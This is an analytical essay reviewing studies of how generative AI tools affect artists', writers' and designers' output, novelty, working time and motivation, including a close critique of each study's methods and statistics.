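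New ideas among the adopters were concentrated in a small group at first but later spread more widely. Before the generators arrived, the top 10% of contributors accounted for nearly 35% of frontier works, and their share grew after Midjourney's release. By the last six months of 2023 it had fallen to about 23%, as more of the other adopters reached the frontier at least occasionally. Among non-adopters, the top 10% accounted for more than 30% throughout.

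Zhou and colleagues called the 20% of adopters with the most frontier works over the whole period "masterminds". The label may overstate their inventiveness, because these artists also posted 4.4 times as many works as the rest. To separate inventiveness from volume, the researchers randomly discarded about 48% of the adopters' works, leaving as many as the matched non-adopters had posted. Adopters had on average 2.2% more frontier works than non-adopters when all their works were counted, but 2.1% fewer after this adjustment.

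Zhou and colleagues conclude that adopters found more new ideas because they made more attempts (what they call the productivity effect), although each attempt was less likely to succeed (the dilution effect). They found no sign of a further gain from people and AI working well together.

The random discarding of pictures may make adopters look slightly worse than they are. An artist who could post only half as many pictures would probably drop near-duplicates first and keep the strangest picture, but a random draw is as likely to remove that picture as any other. Some of the dilution may therefore come from adopters being less selective about what they post, rather than from poorer ideas.

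The effect also varied with how widely the artists had explored subjects before. Those who had explored few posted much more after adopting the generators, and found many more new ideas as a result. Artists who had already explored widely barely changed how much they posted, and seem to have stayed as deliberate as before.

### Whether the generators caused the changes

Because the artists chose when to adopt, a burst of enthusiasm for making art could have led someone both to try a generator and to post more. Zhou and Lee's results held up when they looked for signs of such bursts and when they compared adopters with weighted combinations of other artists whose earlier records matched theirs. For the novelty measures, however, most artists had only about three months of data before adoption and seven after, which is not much for establishing a trend.

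Part of the jump in the month of adoption comes from the method. An artist's first AI post sets the adoption date, so every adopter posted at least one work that month, while artists in the comparison group may have posted nothing. The later months don't have this problem.

Artists who adopt AI can also differ from those who don't. On Pixiv, the Japanese platform for anime-style art, Kim and colleagues found that established artists were more likely to adopt AI if they had joined recently and posted often. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists later used AI for most of their posts. Illustrators who joined after the new generator's launch made 89.5% of the site's AI content, but comparisons of the same artists before and after adoption cannot include them.

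Zhou and colleagues inferred adoption from tags, so any artists who used AI without saying so would have been in the comparison group, where their extra posts would make the measured effect too small. The researchers calculated that their conclusions would hold even if 30% of the comparison group were hidden users, though this many would roughly halve the estimates.

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, looked at about 8,000 artists on the art site DeviantArt who had not disclosed any AI use. The site automatically labels AI pictures using information stored in the image file, and only four of these artists had a picture with that label. This is some evidence that undisclosed use was rare, but the label could miss a picture whose file no longer held this information, or a hand-painted work that began as a generated sketch.

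A more serious problem is that the arrival of AI changed what the other artists did. In November 2022 DeviantArt launched its own image generator and by default let it train on members' art, which angered many of them. Lin found that digital artists who didn't use AI then posted 21% fewer works, compared with artists who made jewellery, dolls and other crafts. Those who also had Instagram accounts did not post less there, so apparently they were still making art but keeping it off DeviantArt.

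A 21% fall in the comparison group would make adopters seem to post 27% more even if their own output hadn't changed. A 10.1% fall, as on Pixiv, would make the apparent gain 11%. Either fall could explain much of the lasting 25% gain, but not the doubling in the month after adoption. Lin's figure comes from artists whose work the site had featured, so it may not apply to Zhou and Lee's much broader group.

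Lin also found that established artists who took up AI posted 55% to 60% more, so adopters' output probably did rise. How much it rose in the long run is less certain. Site policy alone can change how much people post. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* reports that artists became less active on one Chinese platform after it launched an image generator, and more active on another after it banned AI art.

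The audience changed too, which makes the rise in favourites hard to interpret. If 1,000 people view a picture and 20 mark it as a favourite, the rate is 2%. If 333 viewers who dislike AI art then stop opening such pictures, the same 20 favourites come from 667 views, and the rate rises to 3% although the picture is no better. Enthusiasts for AI art who joined the site would also have raised the rate.

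Data from Pixiv provide direct evidence of such shifts in attention. After the generator's launch, bookmarks per illustration made without AI fell by about 30% relative to comics. Viewers showed no general preference for AI pictures. In the first three months after posting, AI illustrations by established artists averaged 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for their other illustrations.

Even if the generators caused all these changes, a drop in the average novelty of posted work does not show that artists lost ability. Zhou and Lee compared works that people made with the tool available and did not test anyone without it. A poster designer who used to draw four versions and post the best one might now generate ten and post them all, which would lower the average novelty of their posts even if they could still draw the original four.

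Novelty also depends on what other people are making. An artist who has painted neon dragons for years becomes less novel by this measure when thousands of people start generating them, even if the artist's work hasn't changed. A higher peak in novelty doesn't prove that an artist is more inventive, since the generator may have produced the unusual picture by chance.

### AI text in self-published fiction

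When many people can produce more, it also affects people who don't use the tools. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran the full text of each book through an AI detector and matched the results to daily sales. They sampled books randomly within each genre, but excluded those that had hardly sold.

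| Share of text that the detector flagged as AI | Books | Copies sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The books with the most AI text sold worse than average and made up only 10% of the top 5% of books by sales. But their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful one earned $643,000 in its first year.

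The number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that each book earns less because so many similar ones compete with it. (Zhou and colleagues use the same word for a falling rate of new ideas.)

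These growth figures overstate the increase in new releases. The sample starts with books released in January 2023 and adds each quarter's releases to the earlier ones, so at a constant release rate it would have reached 13 times its initial size by early 2026. It reached 38.3 times its initial size, which means that releases averaged about three times their initial rate. Revenue per selling book would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, because the later quarters include many books that are past their launch.

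A better comparison uses only each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. By that measure, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genre groups, after a rise in 2024. For books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the entry of poorly selling AI books can't be the whole explanation. In the eighth group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, it rose 35%. AI text had reached that group latest and least. One would expect this pattern if AI books were taking sales from the others, but genres differ in many ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as associational.

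The researchers also tracked 824 author names for up to a year after each one's first book with substantial AI text. They excluded the month of adoption to avoid the built-in jump in the art data. Only 311, or 38%, published more per month than before. Of the 385 who released further books with substantial AI text, 287 published more per month than before, but that group excludes everyone who tried AI once and gave it up. On these figures, AI allowed some authors to publish much more, but most who tried it didn't speed up.

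Books show the same split between peak and average as the art site. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, while average ratings and sales ranks got worse. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of their research, reports that the 200th-best new book in a category and month was better than before, though the top 100 had not improved significantly. Readers who pick from the better books may therefore have gained a little from the increase in releases, even though it lowered the average.

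Reimers and Waldfogel also found that most of the gap in readership between AI books and others came from differences between their authors, rather than from the same authors attracting fewer readers when they used AI. Authors who were active before the new tools arrived released more books in total after that, and they kept releasing about as many books without AI.

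## Illustrators who worked for less time with AI

Art platforms record finished works, but not how long each one took. Chen and colleagues' experiment provides those times because the illustrators recorded themselves at work. Most of them stopped sooner when they used an image generator. Their pictures were on average about as good as before, but many were worse.

The 219 participants were professional and student artists in China with an average age of 23. Only about a quarter had held a full-time job in art or design. On a single day in August or September 2024, each made two illustrations for passages from well-known novels, with a limit of 150 minutes per picture. Everyone made the first without AI. For the second, 168 people could use Tiamat, a Chinese-language image generator comparable to Midjourney, after a 30-minute introduction. The other 51, the control group, again worked without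 AI.

Participants received 100 yuan each. The two tasks each had eight prizes, worth between 2,000 and 10,000 yuan. Pictures made with and without AI competed for the same prizes.

Chen and colleagues used the recordings to capture a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. Twelve experts scored the snapshots and the finished pictures from 0 to 100, and at least five experts scored each image. The experts didn't know who had made a picture or whether AI was involved, and none of them saw two stages of the same picture.

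### The quality curve

A "quality curve" plots the average score against the minutes worked. Without AI, the curve rose steadily for most of the session and gradually slowed, with measurable gains every 15 minutes until the 120-minute mark. With AI, the average reached 53 points after 15 minutes, a score that took 60 minutes to reach without it. The curve then flattened, and by the 60-minute mark the gains were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

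AI's advantage therefore shrank as the session went on. It was clear during the first hour and no longer significant after 90 minutes. Among people who worked for the full 150 minutes, pictures made with and without AI scored about the same.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generator immediately supplying detail that an illustrator would otherwise add by hand. The illustrator can then adjust small things or try another idea, but neither necessarily improves the picture. Someone drawing by hand is still filling in the picture after an hour, so more time nearly always helps.

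They call the flattening "a mathematical inevitability" if excellent work takes as long as it did before. That is true, because a faster start then leaves fewer points to gain in the remaining time. But the assumption wouldn't hold for a tool that also sped up the finishing, so not every generator has to cause the flattening.

The later parts of both curves include only people who were still working. If those people differed from the ones who had left, the curves could flatten even if no individual's progress slowed. Chen and colleagues found similar curves for people who finished their first picture early and those who finished it late, which is reassuring. They also ran a weaker check, which fills in missing scores by repeating each person's last one. This assumes that someone who stopped after an hour would have gained nothing by continuing.

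### When to stop working

An illustrator deciding whether to continue can compare what more time would add to the picture with what the time is worth. Let Q(t) be the quality after t minutes, and let c be the smallest gain per minute that the illustrator considers worth the work. The illustrator stops when

$$Q'(t)<c$$

Q′(t) is the slope of the quality curve, or how much quality rises with each extra unit of time. The rule doesn't include the curve's height, so a tool can make the picture better at every point in the work and still make it sensible to stop earlier. The scores in this example are invented, but they roughly follow the pattern that Chen and colleagues found.

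| Minutes worked | Score without AI | Gain over the last half hour | Score with AI | Gain over the last half hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35 | 35 | 60 | 60 |
| 60 | 53 | 18 | 66 | 6 |
| 90 | 63 | 10 | 69 | 3 |
| 120 | 69 | 6 | 71 | 2 |
| 150 | 72 | 3 | 72 | 1 |

Suppose an illustrator will work another half hour only if it adds at least 5 points. Without AI, the illustrator stops after 120 minutes with a score of 69. With AI, the illustrator stops after 60 minutes with a score of 66. Working the full 120 minutes with AI would have given 71, so the tool adds 2 points. Stopping an hour early lowers the score by 5, for a net loss of 3.

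A less patient illustrator will work another half hour only if it adds at least 12 points to the score. Without AI, this person would stop after 60 minutes and score 53. With AI, they would stop after 30 minutes and score 60. So AI improves this illustrator's picture, although it makes the patient illustrator's picture worse.

The patient illustrator made a reasonable choice, giving up only 3 points to save an hour they value at 10. But a theatre that pays a fixed price for a poster gets a worse picture and none of the time saved.

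### Less time and about the same average quality

Illustrators with access to AI spent 24 minutes less on their second picture than the controls did, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. About a fifth of those with access never used the generator, so the reduction among users was probably about 30 minutes.

Without AI, illustrators most often worked up to the 150-minute limit. With AI, a second peak in finishing times appeared at around 60 minutes, about when the average gains had faded. There was no such peak among the controls or the people who declined to use AI. The limit may also hide part of the effect, because some people who reached it without AI might otherwise have continued.

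Average final quality was 0.15 standard deviations higher with access to AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.1 to +0.4, so the data are compatible with a slight loss or a moderate gain.

Among the illustrators offered AI, 77% spent less time on their second picture than on their first. About 64% scored higher on the second picture and 36% scored lower. Most of those who scored lower had also worked for less time (30% of all illustrators offered AI), as one would expect if they had stopped early and accepted lower quality.

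However, Chen and colleagues don't have enough evidence to attribute the lower scores of this 36% to AI. Scores vary from one picture to the next, so if the generator had no effect and average scores stayed the same, about half of the illustrators would still have scored lower the second time. The paper reports that the combined pattern of changes in time and quality differed from the controls' (p = 0.005), but it doesn't say how many controls scored lower on their second picture. Readers need that number to tell how many illustrators would have done better without the generator.

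### Lower returns or lower motivation

The paper's title says that AI makes motivation worse. Chen and colleagues infer this from the flatter curve and from the illustrators stopping earlier, but report no direct measure of how much the illustrators wanted to do good work. People who want a good picture as much as before may still stop earlier if more work barely improves it.

Their own analysis of stopping mostly supports this second reading. For each quarter of an hour, they estimated how the chance of stopping depended on how much the picture had just improved. When the gain was 10 points smaller, the chance of stopping was 3 percentage points higher. This relationship was the same for both pictures in both groups, so the illustrators with AI seem to have traded quality against time as they had before.

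The paper also doesn't discuss one complication in its estimates. Among illustrators with access to AI, the estimated chance of stopping after a quarter of an hour that added nothing rose from 10.1% for the first picture to 17.2% for the second. Among the controls, it rose only from 10.7% to 12.3%. So people with AI were more likely to stop work on the second picture even after the same recent gain.

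This could be a sign of lower motivation, but there are other explanations. The estimates are imprecise, so the larger rise among people with AI may be chance. Different experts scored successive snapshots, which adds noise to the measured gains and makes stopping look less dependent on them than it is. Illustrators may also have expected the next hour to add little, however much the last fifteen minutes had added. The simplest explanation is that they responded sensibly to lower returns, though they may also have lost some interest. HKU Bulletin's *Artists’ Dilemma* (2026), an article in the university's magazine that quotes Gong, also calls the early stopping "a rational trade-off", but repeats the phrase "worse motivation".

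Writers who were offered AI spent less time on a task and enjoyed it more. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 444 professionals two short writing tasks, such as press releases and reports, and offered half of the group ChatGPT for the second task. Access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 37%, raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations, and raised enjoyment of the task by 0.40 standard deviations.

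The writers had little reason to keep working once they had the chatbot's text. About 68% of those offered ChatGPT said they submitted its first answer unedited. Among people who pasted in a large block of text, the time they spent working afterward was unrelated to their grade, even when top grades earned extra money. Time spent was also almost unrelated to final quality for the illustrators with AI.

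To separate the tool's help from the writers' choice of when to stop, Noy and Zhang also required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task, with or without ChatGPT. Grades in this group rose by a similar 0.39 standard deviations with ChatGPT, but the estimate was imprecise because the group was smaller (p = 0.13). Requiring some illustrators to work for the full 150 minutes would have shown how much quality was lost by stopping early.

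Another approach is to fix the quality of the work and let the time vary. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, a tool that edits screen designs from written requests. All four authors work for Figma, which sells the tool. The 50 product designers and 50 product managers had to match a picture of the finished design, so nobody could stop at a rougher version.

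The product designers who completed the tasks took about 41 minutes on average. Those with the tool were seven and a half minutes faster in one analysis (barely significant, p = 0.049) and three minutes faster in another (not significant). These designers had a fixed target, so their small time saving fits the idea that much of the illustrators' saving came from being free to choose when to stop. But the two groups' tasks and tools were very different, and product managers, who had less design experience, saved almost 23 minutes even with a fixed target.

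Workers in general may also take some of the benefit of AI as free time. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers. Among those who had used AI at work in the past week, the time they said it saved was almost unrelated to changes in their output (a correlation of 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job, though the figures are the workers' own estimates. An illustrator who finishes early with AI could likewise be taking free time without having lost interest in drawing.

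Some researchers have measured motivation directly. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 201 Americans to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, averaged 4.9 out of 7 for the solo work and 4.1 for the AI-assisted work. Participants also felt less personal connection to the AI-assisted work. However, people may use AI mostly for projects they care less about, which could explain the difference. In the study of over 3,500 people described earlier, intrinsic motivation fell by 11% when people moved on to work without AI, according to Fortune (2025). AI may well reduce motivation in some settings, but shorter working times alone are poor evidence that it does.

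Illustrators who stop early when working with AI put in less effort, but they haven't necessarily lost ability. One who stops after an hour may still draw as well as ever by hand, at least until the lack of practice weakens their skill.

### A weaker link between a person's two scores

Among the controls, people who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43. Among people who used AI for the second picture, the correlation was only 0.13, which is not significantly different from zero. Squaring these correlations shows that first scores account for about 18% of the variation in second scores among the controls and under 2% among the AI users.

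Noy and Zhang found a similar change among writers, from 0.49 without ChatGPT to 0.25 with it. Writers who had low first grades gained the most. The illustrators with the lowest first scores also gained the most on average, but the differences between stronger and weaker illustrators were not significant.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator took over much of the drawing, so drawing technique mattered less and the ability to come up with a good idea mattered more. Luck could also explain the result, because the first score will predict the second poorly if the quality of a picture depends heavily on what the generator happens to return. A third picture, also made with AI, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the same people did well both times with AI, they would have some skill at using it; otherwise, the scores would mostly reflect luck.

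The comparison is also uncertain, because it compares people who chose to use AI with controls who had no choice, and because a rough test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.05. If the result holds up, a theatre will learn little from a portfolio of AI-assisted posters about how well the designer draws by hand.

### Whether the pictures became more alike

Chen and colleagues state that similarity between the pictures "does not decline with AI usage", and conclude that collective diversity was preserved. The first statement doesn't support the second, because diversity falls when similarity rises, and "does not decline" would be true even if similarity had risen sharply.

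A figure in the paper's appendix tests the claim that diversity was preserved. Like Zhou and Lee, the researchers made embeddings from short AI-written descriptions of the pictures. They then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures for the same passage. The figure shows the distribution and mean of these values for each group. If the AI group's mean similarity stayed the same or fell from the first picture to the second, relative to the controls', that would support the claim. But the paper's text gives neither the means nor a test of the difference, so the claim remains unproven.

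Even an unchanged mean would be limited evidence. The illustrators all worked from set passages, so one-sentence descriptions would tend to be similar with or without AI. The descriptions would also leave out most changes in style, such as the fall in visual novelty among Zhou and Lee's artists. The control group is very small for this purpose. With 12 passages, an average of only about four controls illustrated each one in either round, which gives about six pairs per passage.

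### A second picture, made with a 2024 tool

Illustrators could use AI only for the second picture, after up to two and a half hours of drawing and a half-hour lesson. By then, they may have been especially willing to accept what the generator produced, while someone starting fresh might have kept working for longer. The control group accounts for ordinary tiredness and practice, and its quality curves were similar for both pictures, but it can't show how tired people respond to being offered a quick way to finish. Giving half of the illustrators AI for the first picture would have tested this, though using AI first might have affected their work on the second.

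The quality curves are also based on fewer people than the main results, because only 146 of the 219 participants supplied usable video. Those 146 were on average about two years older than the rest. The estimates of total time and final quality compare the full groups.

The prizes may have affected when people stopped. Each task had only eight, so an illustrator who didn't expect to win one had little financial reason to improve a decent picture. A freelancer who hopes a client will return has a stronger reason to continue, and might do so even when extra time improves the picture only slightly.

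The 60-minute mark may also be specific to the generators of 2024. Progress slowed when the illustrators began making fine adjustments, which newer tools are meant to make easier. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), for example, advertises faster generation and more precise editing that keeps characters and other details consistent between rounds. Illustrators may have a reason to continue past the first hour if such tools make late changes more worthwhile, but progress could level off even sooner if the tools mainly produce a better first image.

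## Poster designers with and without design training

The illustrators in Chen and colleagues' experiment could use the generator at any point while making a picture, so the experiment can't show whether it helped more with finding an idea or with carrying it out. Jinghui Hou, Lei Wang and colleagues separated the two stages in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* and compared people with and without design training.

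The first experiment had 192 students at a university known for graphic design. The 84 design majors counted as experts, and the other 108, who studied communication or marketing, counted as novices. Each student made a poster to promote a rural county in southeast China, working from the same photos, news articles and sample ideas. In the ideation stage, which took about 10 minutes on average, they sketched possible designs. In the implementation stage, which took about 27 minutes, they turned the one they preferred into a finished poster.

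Hou and colleagues randomly assigned students to use an early version of Stable Diffusion for ideation, implementation, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work from each stage for novelty, relevance and complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. The raters agreed closely (0.84). They didn't know the purpose of the study, but they could have guessed which work involved AI because a generated picture is easy to tell from a rough sketch.

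### Higher scores for ideas, but no time saved

Hou and colleagues expected AI to make ideation more creative and faster, regardless of a person's training. Compared with the control group, novelty scores were 1.3 points higher among students with AI for ideation only and 0.8 points higher among those with AI for both stages. Complexity scores were 1.4 and 1.0 points higher, but relevance scores were only 0.3 and 0.4 points higher. Design majors and novices gained about equally, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a half-point difference in their gains.

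Ideation took longer with AI, by 7.6 minutes in the first of these groups and 4.4 in the second. The reported averages imply that the control group spent only about 6 minutes on ideation, so AI roughly doubled the time, though the paper calls the increase slight.

Screen recordings show that people used some of that time to try more ideas. Design majors tried 2.9 ideas with AI and 1.9 without it, while novices tried 2.3 and 1.6. Nearly everyone took just one idea forward. This supports the claim that the generator widens the search, but the gain of about one idea is far from the "quasi-infinite variety" that Hou and colleagues say such tools can produce.

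The two groups with AI had the same tool at this stage, yet their novelty gains differed by half a point, more than chance would usually produce. Hou and colleagues suggest that students who expected to have the generator again later may have made less use of it the first time. If so, people who always have a generator may use it less eagerly than people who get it for ten minutes.

### Finishing the poster

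To isolate the effect of AI on implementation, Hou and colleagues measured how much each person's scores rose from the sketch to the finished poster. The table compares students who had AI only for implementation with students who had the same training but never had AI.

| Effect of AI during implementation | Novices | Design majors |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in novelty | +0.62 | +0.24 |
| Gain in relevance | +0.52 | +0.09 |
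| Gain in complexity | +1.01 | +0.21 |
| Minutes spent | +1 | +13 |

The three gains in creativity were statistically significant for novices but not for design majors. Novices saved no time with AI, although Hou and colleagues had predicted that they would. Design majors took 57% longer with AI, according to the paper.

The data don't establish that AI makes novices' posters more original but not those of trained designers. The difference between the two columns is significant only for complexity, which a generator can easily inflate, and, barely, for time. With about 20 design majors in each group, only a large gain in novelty would have shown up. The earlier experiments with writers and illustrators also gave mixed results on whether less skilled people gain more from AI.

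The slowdown was also limited to non-majors. Design majors who had AI in both stages spent about two and a half minutes longer on implementation than design majors who never had it, a difference well within chance. Any explanation of the slowdown has to account for why it affected only non-majors, since both majors and non-majors used the generator to finish their posters.

### Working designers with a newer tool

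Hou and colleagues recruited 120 professional designers for the second experiment, a real competition to advertise a farm product from a low-income area. The designers worked on their own computers, and those with AI used Midjourney V6.1, a more capable generator than the one the students had. The four groups and the ratings were the same as in the first experiment.

With AI, ideation took about 12 minutes longer, and novelty scores were more than 2.6 points higher. Designers who had AI only for implementation spent 14.6 minutes longer on that stage and showed no significant gain in creativity. Those who had it for both stages spent 6.5 minutes longer on implementation, a difference that again could be due to chance. The better generator therefore didn't remove the implementation slowdown, which was again clear only among designers who first used AI at that stage.

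The next table shows novelty relative to the control group. The last column is the sum of the other two, so it only approximates the figure for the finished advertisement.

| AI available for | Lead after ideation | Change during implementation | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation only | +2.7 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
| Implementation only | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Both stages | +2.6 | −1.0 | +1.6 |

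Designers who had AI in both stages produced work no more novel than those who had it only for ideas. Based on these numbers, a professional can generate ideas with AI and finish the work by hand without losing novelty.

In the first experiment, students who used AI only for ideation finished their posters about 13 minutes faster than controls who spent equally long on ideation. For the professionals in the second experiment, the difference was one minute. The second experiment confirms that professionals can be slower with AI, but it included no novices, who might also have been slower with Midjourney.

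### Better ideas or better pictures

At the end of ideation, the raters compared rough sketches with pictures that could look finished, so they may have rewarded how finished the work looked as well as the idea.

The paper's averages imply that the control group's sketches scored about 1.2 for novelty, almost the lowest possible mark, and that their finished posters scored about 1.9. Most students in this group were carrying out a single idea they had already sketched, so part of the 0.7-point rise probably came from drawing the same idea more fully, though some may have thought of something new while making the poster. For comparison, the novelty gain from using AI in ideation averaged about 1.1 points.

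The professionals' scores fit this explanation. Those who used AI for ideas lost about 40% of their lead in novelty, and more than half of their lead in relevance, once everyone had a finished advertisement. Polish may not explain the whole loss, because their high starting scores also left less room to improve. The remaining lead isn't clear evidence of better ideas either, because designers could build their advertisements around the images they had generated.

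Separate experiments confirm that presentation affects ratings of creativity. Kudrowitz, Te and Wallace (2012), in *The influence of sketch quality on perception of product-idea creativity*, had people with different drawing skills sketch the same four ideas for a toaster. Each of 360 reviewers then ranked the four ideas, seeing one sketch of each. An idea was 2.3 times more likely to come first when reviewers saw its best-drawn sketch.

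Sparse drawings seem to get especially low creativity ratings. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), people's creativity ratings correlated with edge density, a measure of how much line and detail fills the picture, at 0.64 for hand-drawn sketches but only 0.17 for AI-generated images. People with richer ideas may draw more, so the first correlation may not all be bias. Language models rated the same sketches lower than people did and the AI images higher, so replacing the human raters with AI would probably make the problem worse.

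One solution is to have everyone hand in the same kind of drawing. In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 students from a range of subjects to sketch a laboratory building on a drawing tablet. One group then generated images with DALL·E 3, while the other browsed real buildings on the architecture site ArchDaily, and both groups revised their sketches. Eight judges rated the sketches, and there was no significant overall difference between the groups.

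This could mean that AI's advantage mostly disappears when nobody can submit a generated picture. Xiao and colleagues had no group that revised without pictures, so it could also mean that looking at real buildings helps as much as generating pictures of imaginary ones. In a further analysis, novices did better with AI than with ArchDaily (p = 0.046), but the judges' ratings were unreliable and the subgroups were tiny.

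My best reading of the poster experiments would be a real gain in ideas, smaller than the scores suggest.

 Having one illustrator redraw every idea in the same style before the rating would show how much smaller.

### Expertise fixation and the evidence from chess

Hou and colleagues attribute the slowdown to expertise fixation, also called the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from finding or using a better one. It comes from long practice, unlike fixation on an example a designer has just seen. In their account, trained designers have a settled way of sketching, colouring and refining a poster, and they spend extra time fitting the generator's output into it because the generator produces the picture quite differently.

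The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In a typical one, the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After five puzzles of this kind, people were given jugs of 23, 49 and 3 with a target of 20. The same method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much quicker.

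Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that over 80% of Luchins's participants missed the shortcut. When a later puzzle could be solved only by the short method, 64% failed it, compared with 5% of people who had not done the practice puzzles.

Bilalić and colleagues then gave strong chess players a position with a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one, and asked them to find the shortest win.

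| Level | Found the shorter win |
|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% |
| International Masters | 50% |
| Masters | 18% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% |

All the chess players who missed the shorter win found it once the experimenters moved one piece to block the well-known one. So they knew enough to find it, but the familiar solution was getting in the way. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that Candidate Masters said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they already had.

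These results show that experts can get stuck, but not that expertise makes getting stuck more likely, since the strongest players were the least affected. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared 17 experts with 17 unrated club players on a problem where a familiar move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move. When that move was a blunder, none of the experts chose it.

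The designers also behaved differently from fixated chess players, who look for a few more seconds and then settle for the familiar answer. The designers worked for longer and changed more. The chess findings make it plausible that habit affects how designers use a generator, but they don't predict this slowdown.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

Hou and colleagues' direct evidence for fixation is a count of revisions in the screen recordings. Design majors who used AI only for implementation made 17.5 revisions on average, against 12.2 for those without AI (p = 0.079). Among the professionals, the averages were 16.3 and 13.0 (p = 0.02). The extra revisions account for some of the time spent, but designers might revise a picture for reasons other than fixation.

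Trained designers might have higher standards, for instance, and notice a badly placed title or a distorted hand that a novice would leave alone. Hou and colleagues cite a study of medical record coding in which senior staff benefited less from an AI tool than junior staff, partly because they spotted more of its mistakes. The raters saw no significant improvement from the designers' extra work, but they scored novelty, relevance and complexity, which careful corrections may not affect. A separate score for workmanship would help test this explanation.

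Lack of practice may also have slowed the design majors. The students had only a short tutorial and rated their familiarity with generative AI at 2.7 out of 7. Inexperience alone can't explain the slowdown, because novices were just as new to the tool and weren't slowed down. But novices had no efficient method of their own to give up. A design major who switches from a practised method to an unpractised one loses more speed, even if they are willing to change.

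Comparison with the group that had AI in both stages helps to choose between these explanations. If habit or high standards caused the slowdown, they should have slowed these designers too. Like the professionals with AI for implementation only, the professionals in this group reported that the work departed from their usual routine, but their slowdown was smaller and not significant. Unlike the implementation-only group, they had already practised with the generator during ideation. They also began implementation with a generated picture, so they didn't have to get the generator to reproduce their own sketch from a description. Both differences could have saved time, and the experiments can't separate their effects.

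Hou and colleagues also considered choice overload, the difficulty of choosing among too many options. During ideation, professionals with AI reported no more of it than those without. But the designers who slowed down most had no AI during ideation, and the study did not test whether the images they generated later overwhelmed them.

A test with a newer tool suggests that the slowdown isn't inevitable. In Stewart and colleagues' 2026 experiment, product designers could attach an existing screen design to their request and go back to manual editing at any time. They were no slower with AI on average, and they saved time on the most complex of the three tasks. Product managers saved time on the simpler ones. Experienced designers can already make simple edits quickly by hand, so the tool can't save them much time on those.

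### Experience as an advantage

Artistic training can also help people use an image generator. Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, gave 50 professional artists and 49 laypeople the same one. Participants wrote short prompts, first to copy a picture as closely as possible and then to make one as different from it as possible.

The artists did slightly better at both, by 0.03 and 0.02 in cosine similarity, and prior experience with AI didn't explain their advantage. The experiment shows that artists' skills carry over to writing prompts. It doesn't show that artists gain more from AI than laypeople do, because everyone used it. Each prompt took at most two minutes and nobody had to finish a piece by hand, so the artists' usual working methods had little chance to interfere.

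In *The Double-Edged Sword of Creative Control in Designer-AI Co-Creation*, Gong and Chen (2026) asked whether experience changes how designers respond to being in charge of the AI. They had 226 designers and design students read about someone designing a smart speaker with AI. In one version, the designer set the direction and the AI carried it out. In the other, the AI led and the designer chose among its proposals. Participants then imagined they had done the work themselves and rated their sense of ownership, mental load and creativity.

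Being in control was associated with both more ownership and more mental load. Gong and Chen estimated each indirect effect on creativity by multiplying two links, from control to the feeling and from the feeling to creativity:

$$\text{ownership: } 0.42\times0.38\approx0.16 \qquad \text{load: } 0.26\times(-0.28)\approx-0.07$$

The two effects were +0.24 and −0.04 for people with about eight years' experience, a clear net benefit from control. They were +0.12 and −0.11 for people with less than a year's experience, so they almost cancelled out.

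This fits Hou and colleagues' advice to let expert designers decide when and how to use the generator. But Gong and Chen's participants only imagined the work, without using AI or designing anything, and imagining a demanding job is much less tiring than doing it. The study measured creativity by how much participants agreed with statements such as "I believe I demonstrated creativity in this task". It is therefore evidence about what designers expect of themselves, but only weak evidence about whether experienced designers make better posters when they are in control.

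### No second poster

None of these experiments tested what designers could do alone after using AI. The closest were Hou and colleagues' ideation-only groups, who had to finish their posters without the generator. During this implementation stage, the professionals' scores rose by about a point less than the control group's. This isn't evidence of weaker ability, because they were still working on ideas they had found with AI, which had started with much higher scores.

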